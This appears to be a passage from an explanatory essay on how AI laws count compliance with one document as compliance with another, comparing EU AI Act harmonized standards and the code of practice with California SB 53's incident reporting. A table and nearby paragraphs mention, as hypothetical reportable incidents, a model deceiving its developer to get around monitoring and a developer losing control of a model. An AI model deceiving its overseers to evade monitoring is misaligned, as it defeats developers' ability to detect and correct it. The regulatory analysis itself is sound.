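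Another difficulty is that pieces of evidence can depend on each other. If two teams analyze the same 300 tests and the author combines their reports as independent, the method treats them as 600 tests and halves the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues provide a different operation for dependent evidence, which averages the opinions. This solves the problem only if the author knows that the evidence overlaps. The formulas also cannot account for a defeater that nobody has thought of, unless an expert lowers some number to allow for it.

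Defenders can reply that people who write "very low risk" have made the same judgments without stating them. Herd and colleagues also distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, which a single probability would not do. Two claims can both have an expected probability of 50%, one because nobody has tested it and the other because it failed half of a thousand tests.

Calculating the numbers seems worthwhile for finding the weakest steps and seeing how much the conclusion changes when an expert's estimate changes. The final figure deserves much less trust, and a regulator shouldn't approve a system just because that figure exceeds some cutoff. But replacing numbers with words can also mislead. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by describing its acceleration as "roughly two" rather than "less than two".

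## Laws that count compliance with one document as compliance with another

A legislature can enact that anyone who complies with document P also counts as complying with document Q, even if P does not imply Q. It does not have to argue that the evidence supports the claim, as someone writing a safety case does.

Suppose a law requires shops to answer complaints within 10 days, while an industry code allows 14. Following the code doesn't imply obeying the law, because a shop could answer on day 12. The legislature can't change this relationship between the two documents by declaring otherwise, but it can change the law. If it enacts that shops that follow the code count as compliant, a shop with behaviors M complies when

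M ⊆ Q or M ⊆ P.

Every shop that satisfies P passes this test, so P implies the amended law. P still doesn't imply the original duty, and some customers will wait 14 days for an answer. When a law counts compliance with one document as compliance with another, lawyers call it deeming.

A presumption is weaker. The test is still M ⊆ Q, but the authorities must treat a shop that satisfies P as satisfying Q until someone shows that it doesn't. An even weaker law only lets the shop offer its compliance with P as evidence, and the authorities decide how much weight to give it.

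### Harmonized standards and the EU code of practice

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, requires authorities to presume that a high-risk AI system or general-purpose AI model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonized standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Harmonized standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

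Because of that limit, a standard on risk management creates no presumption about data quality. According to the European Commission, an annex will show how much each standard covers by matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. NIST recommends similar comparisons, but here the result has legal force.

Codes of practice have a different status from harmonized standards. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the current text of the Act's rules for all general-purpose models, lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is published. The next sentence grants a presumption of conformity for following harmonized standards, but doesn't mention codes. Article 55 repeats both sentences for models that pose systemic risks. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate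 means of compliance.

The general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, doesn't carry a presumption of conformity, though commentators have disagreed about this. In its opinion of August 1, 2025, the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. That judgment about the document doesn't establish that a company that signs the code obeys the law. The code's objectives, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

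The legislature has since confirmed this reading. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, says in its preamble that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A preamble cannot override a law's articles, but here it agrees with them. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

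Signing still helps in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce fines for companies that do. A provider can sign only part of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

### Whether a company can lose the presumption

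Article 40 doesn't specify whether an authority can rebut the presumption, but Article 79 implies that it can. When a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, Article 79 requires it to indicate the cause, and one of the listed causes is a shortcoming in a harmonized standard. An authority could never give that cause if following the standard conclusively proved compliance.

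So an authority can defeat the presumption by showing either that the system doesn't conform to the standard or that it conforms but still breaks the law. Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *Harmonised standards* describes the presumption as moving the burden of proof from the provider to the authority. The Act doesn't use those words, but they describe its practical effect reasonably well. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and if the Commission then withdraws it from the Official Journal, providers can no longer rely on it for a presumption.

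The July 2026 amendments added a stronger rule for cybersecurity. It applies to high-risk AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If such a system meets that law's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the matter, the system "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. An authority that disputes this apparently has to show that the system doesn't meet those conditions.

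| Legal device | Example | Result if a company follows the recognized document but falls short of the original duty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to rely | the code of practice | a violation, with adherence to the code as evidence in the company's favor |
| Presumption | harmonized standards | a violation, once someone rebuts the presumption |
| Deeming | the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements | no violation while the conditions are met |

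A legislature can count compliance with one document as compliance with another before anyone can fully compare the two. Under the July 2026 amendments, AI systems in machinery that conform to the AI Act's standards are presumed to meet the machinery law's health and safety requirements for such systems until that law has AI standards of its own. But the Commission still has to add AI requirements to the machinery law, and they need not apply until August 2028.

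### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

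The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the rules become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025.

The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities share enforcement of the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, such as the requirement that chatbots tell people they are dealing with an AI.

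The presumption in Article 40 has had little effect so far. Article 40 has applied since August 2, but the July amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did so partly because the standards were late. The European Commission describes the harmonized standards in development as covering high-risk systems, so for now, providers of general-purpose models can use the code or their own evidence to show compliance.

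### How California can recognize a federal rule

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also lets the office adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, though it doesn't have to require reports to California.

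A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to the office that it intends to comply through the federal document. The developer is then "deemed in compliance" with California's section on incident reporting to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The rest of SB 53 still applies, so a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework.

If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. In the notation used earlier, the declaration changes the developer's test from M ⊆ Q to M ⊆ P, rather than just adding a second way to comply. Suppose the federal rule requires a report within 3 days and California's requires one within 15. A developer that reports on day 10 violates California law if it has made the declaration, but complies if it hasn't.

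Normally voluntary federal guidance can become binding in the same way. A developer violates California law if it declares its intent to follow designated guidance but doesn't follow it. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause includes failures to report an incident as the section requires, so it probably covers a missed federal report. It is less clear whether it covers a breach of a minor federal requirement about the report's format.

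The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke a designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. The office had not designated any federal document when SB 53 took effect. Any later designation must be a regulation, so a developer can look it up. Without a designation, the developer must report to California as usual.

### Incident reporting in the EU and California

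SB 53 recognizes only federal documents, so following the EU's code doesn't count as complying with SB 53. Comparing the two is still useful because the office would have to make the same kind of comparison before designating a federal rule. Here, P is the code's commitment on incident reporting and Q is the corresponding section of SB 53.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports.

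| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| First report | within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Later reports | every 4 weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution | optional amendments |
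| Recipient | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | the Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |

Both documents bind companies, and a large developer will often be subject to both. However, the code covers "serious incidents" while SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", and neither category contains the other.

| Event | First report under the code | First report under SB 53 |
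|---|---|---|
| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid, but nobody is hurt and the damage is under $1 billion | 2 days | none |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | 5 days | none |
| A developer loses control of a model, which causes a death | 10 days | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but does no harm | probably none | 15 days |

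The law firm BCLP also lists the 2-day and 5-day deadlines in its summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The last row of the table is a counterexample to the claim that P implies Q. A company could follow the code fully without reporting the deception, because the code mostly requires reports of harms that have already happened. SB 53 treats deception as a warning worth reporting, except in tests designed to elicit it.

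Even when both documents require a report, complying with the code doesn't guarantee compliance with California's requirements. The code's ordinary deadlines are at least as short as California's, although the two can start running at slightly different times. But the code has no equivalent of California's 24-hour report, and a report sent to Brussels doesn't reach California. When an incident occurs, the difference in recipient is enough to prevent P from implying Q.

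SB 53 itself settles the difference in recipient, since a designated federal rule need not involve California at all. The office would have to decide whether the federal rule's triggers and deadlines were substantially equivalent to SB 53's. If the federal rule copied the EU's triggers, it would be stricter than SB 53 about stolen weights and weaker about deception, and the office would have to decide whether the first difference could make up for the second. Under logical implication it couldn't, because a single gap breaks the implication, but the word "substantially" allows the office to decide that it could.

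It is also hard to tell whether a company satisfies either document. A company that files no reports may have had no incidents, or it may not have noticed them. SB 53's deadlines run from discovery, so a company doesn't have to report incidents it never discovers. The code goes further. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers, and let users and other outsiders report them, as Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes.

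Perfect compliance with these duties wouldn't show that a model behaves well. A company whose model causes ten serious incidents complies with the reporting rules if it reports all ten on time. Most duties in these laws bind companies rather than models, and a model could obey or break only about a third of the rules that Rhodes and Singer took from AI transparency laws. A provider could therefore meet every commitment in the EU's code while its model failed most of the LARA scenarios on EU law.

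### The case for and against recognition

The main argument for recognition is that companies may otherwise have to test, document and report the same thing several times for different authorities, which costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. After a serious incident, filing a second report can also take staff time away from fixing the problem. The Commission promised companies that sign the code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

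Legal certainty is valuable because laws on AI are often vague. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A standard can turn that phrase into requirements that engineers can test. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislation setting only the essential requirements and standards supplying the technical details. A presumption of compliance lets companies rely on the standard before anyone has settled what the law means.

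The objection to recognition is that it can let developers lawfully skip a requirement that the recognized document lacks. If California designated a federal rule that didn't mention deception, a developer that had declared its intent to follow that rule could legally choose not to report a model that had deceived it. The public might think the original protection still applied, since SB 53 would still list deception as a reportable incident. State officials could also miss information they need in an emergency, because the reports might go only to the federal government.

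Recognition also gives power to whoever writes the recognized document. Experts from industry, academia and civil society help draft the EU's standards, and companies have an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. A weak standard would affect every company that relies on it, whereas a mistake in one company's own safety argument affects only that company.

Deeming works well for administrative differences, such as which office receives a report, provided the offices share what they receive. A presumption seems better for safety requirements, because an authority that discovers a gap can still enforce the original duty. SB 53 would be safer if the office could designate a federal rule for some kinds of incident and keep California's reporting duty for the rest. The phrase "to the extent" in its deeming clause may already allow this, but the office would do better to say so in the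 regulation than to leave developers guessing.
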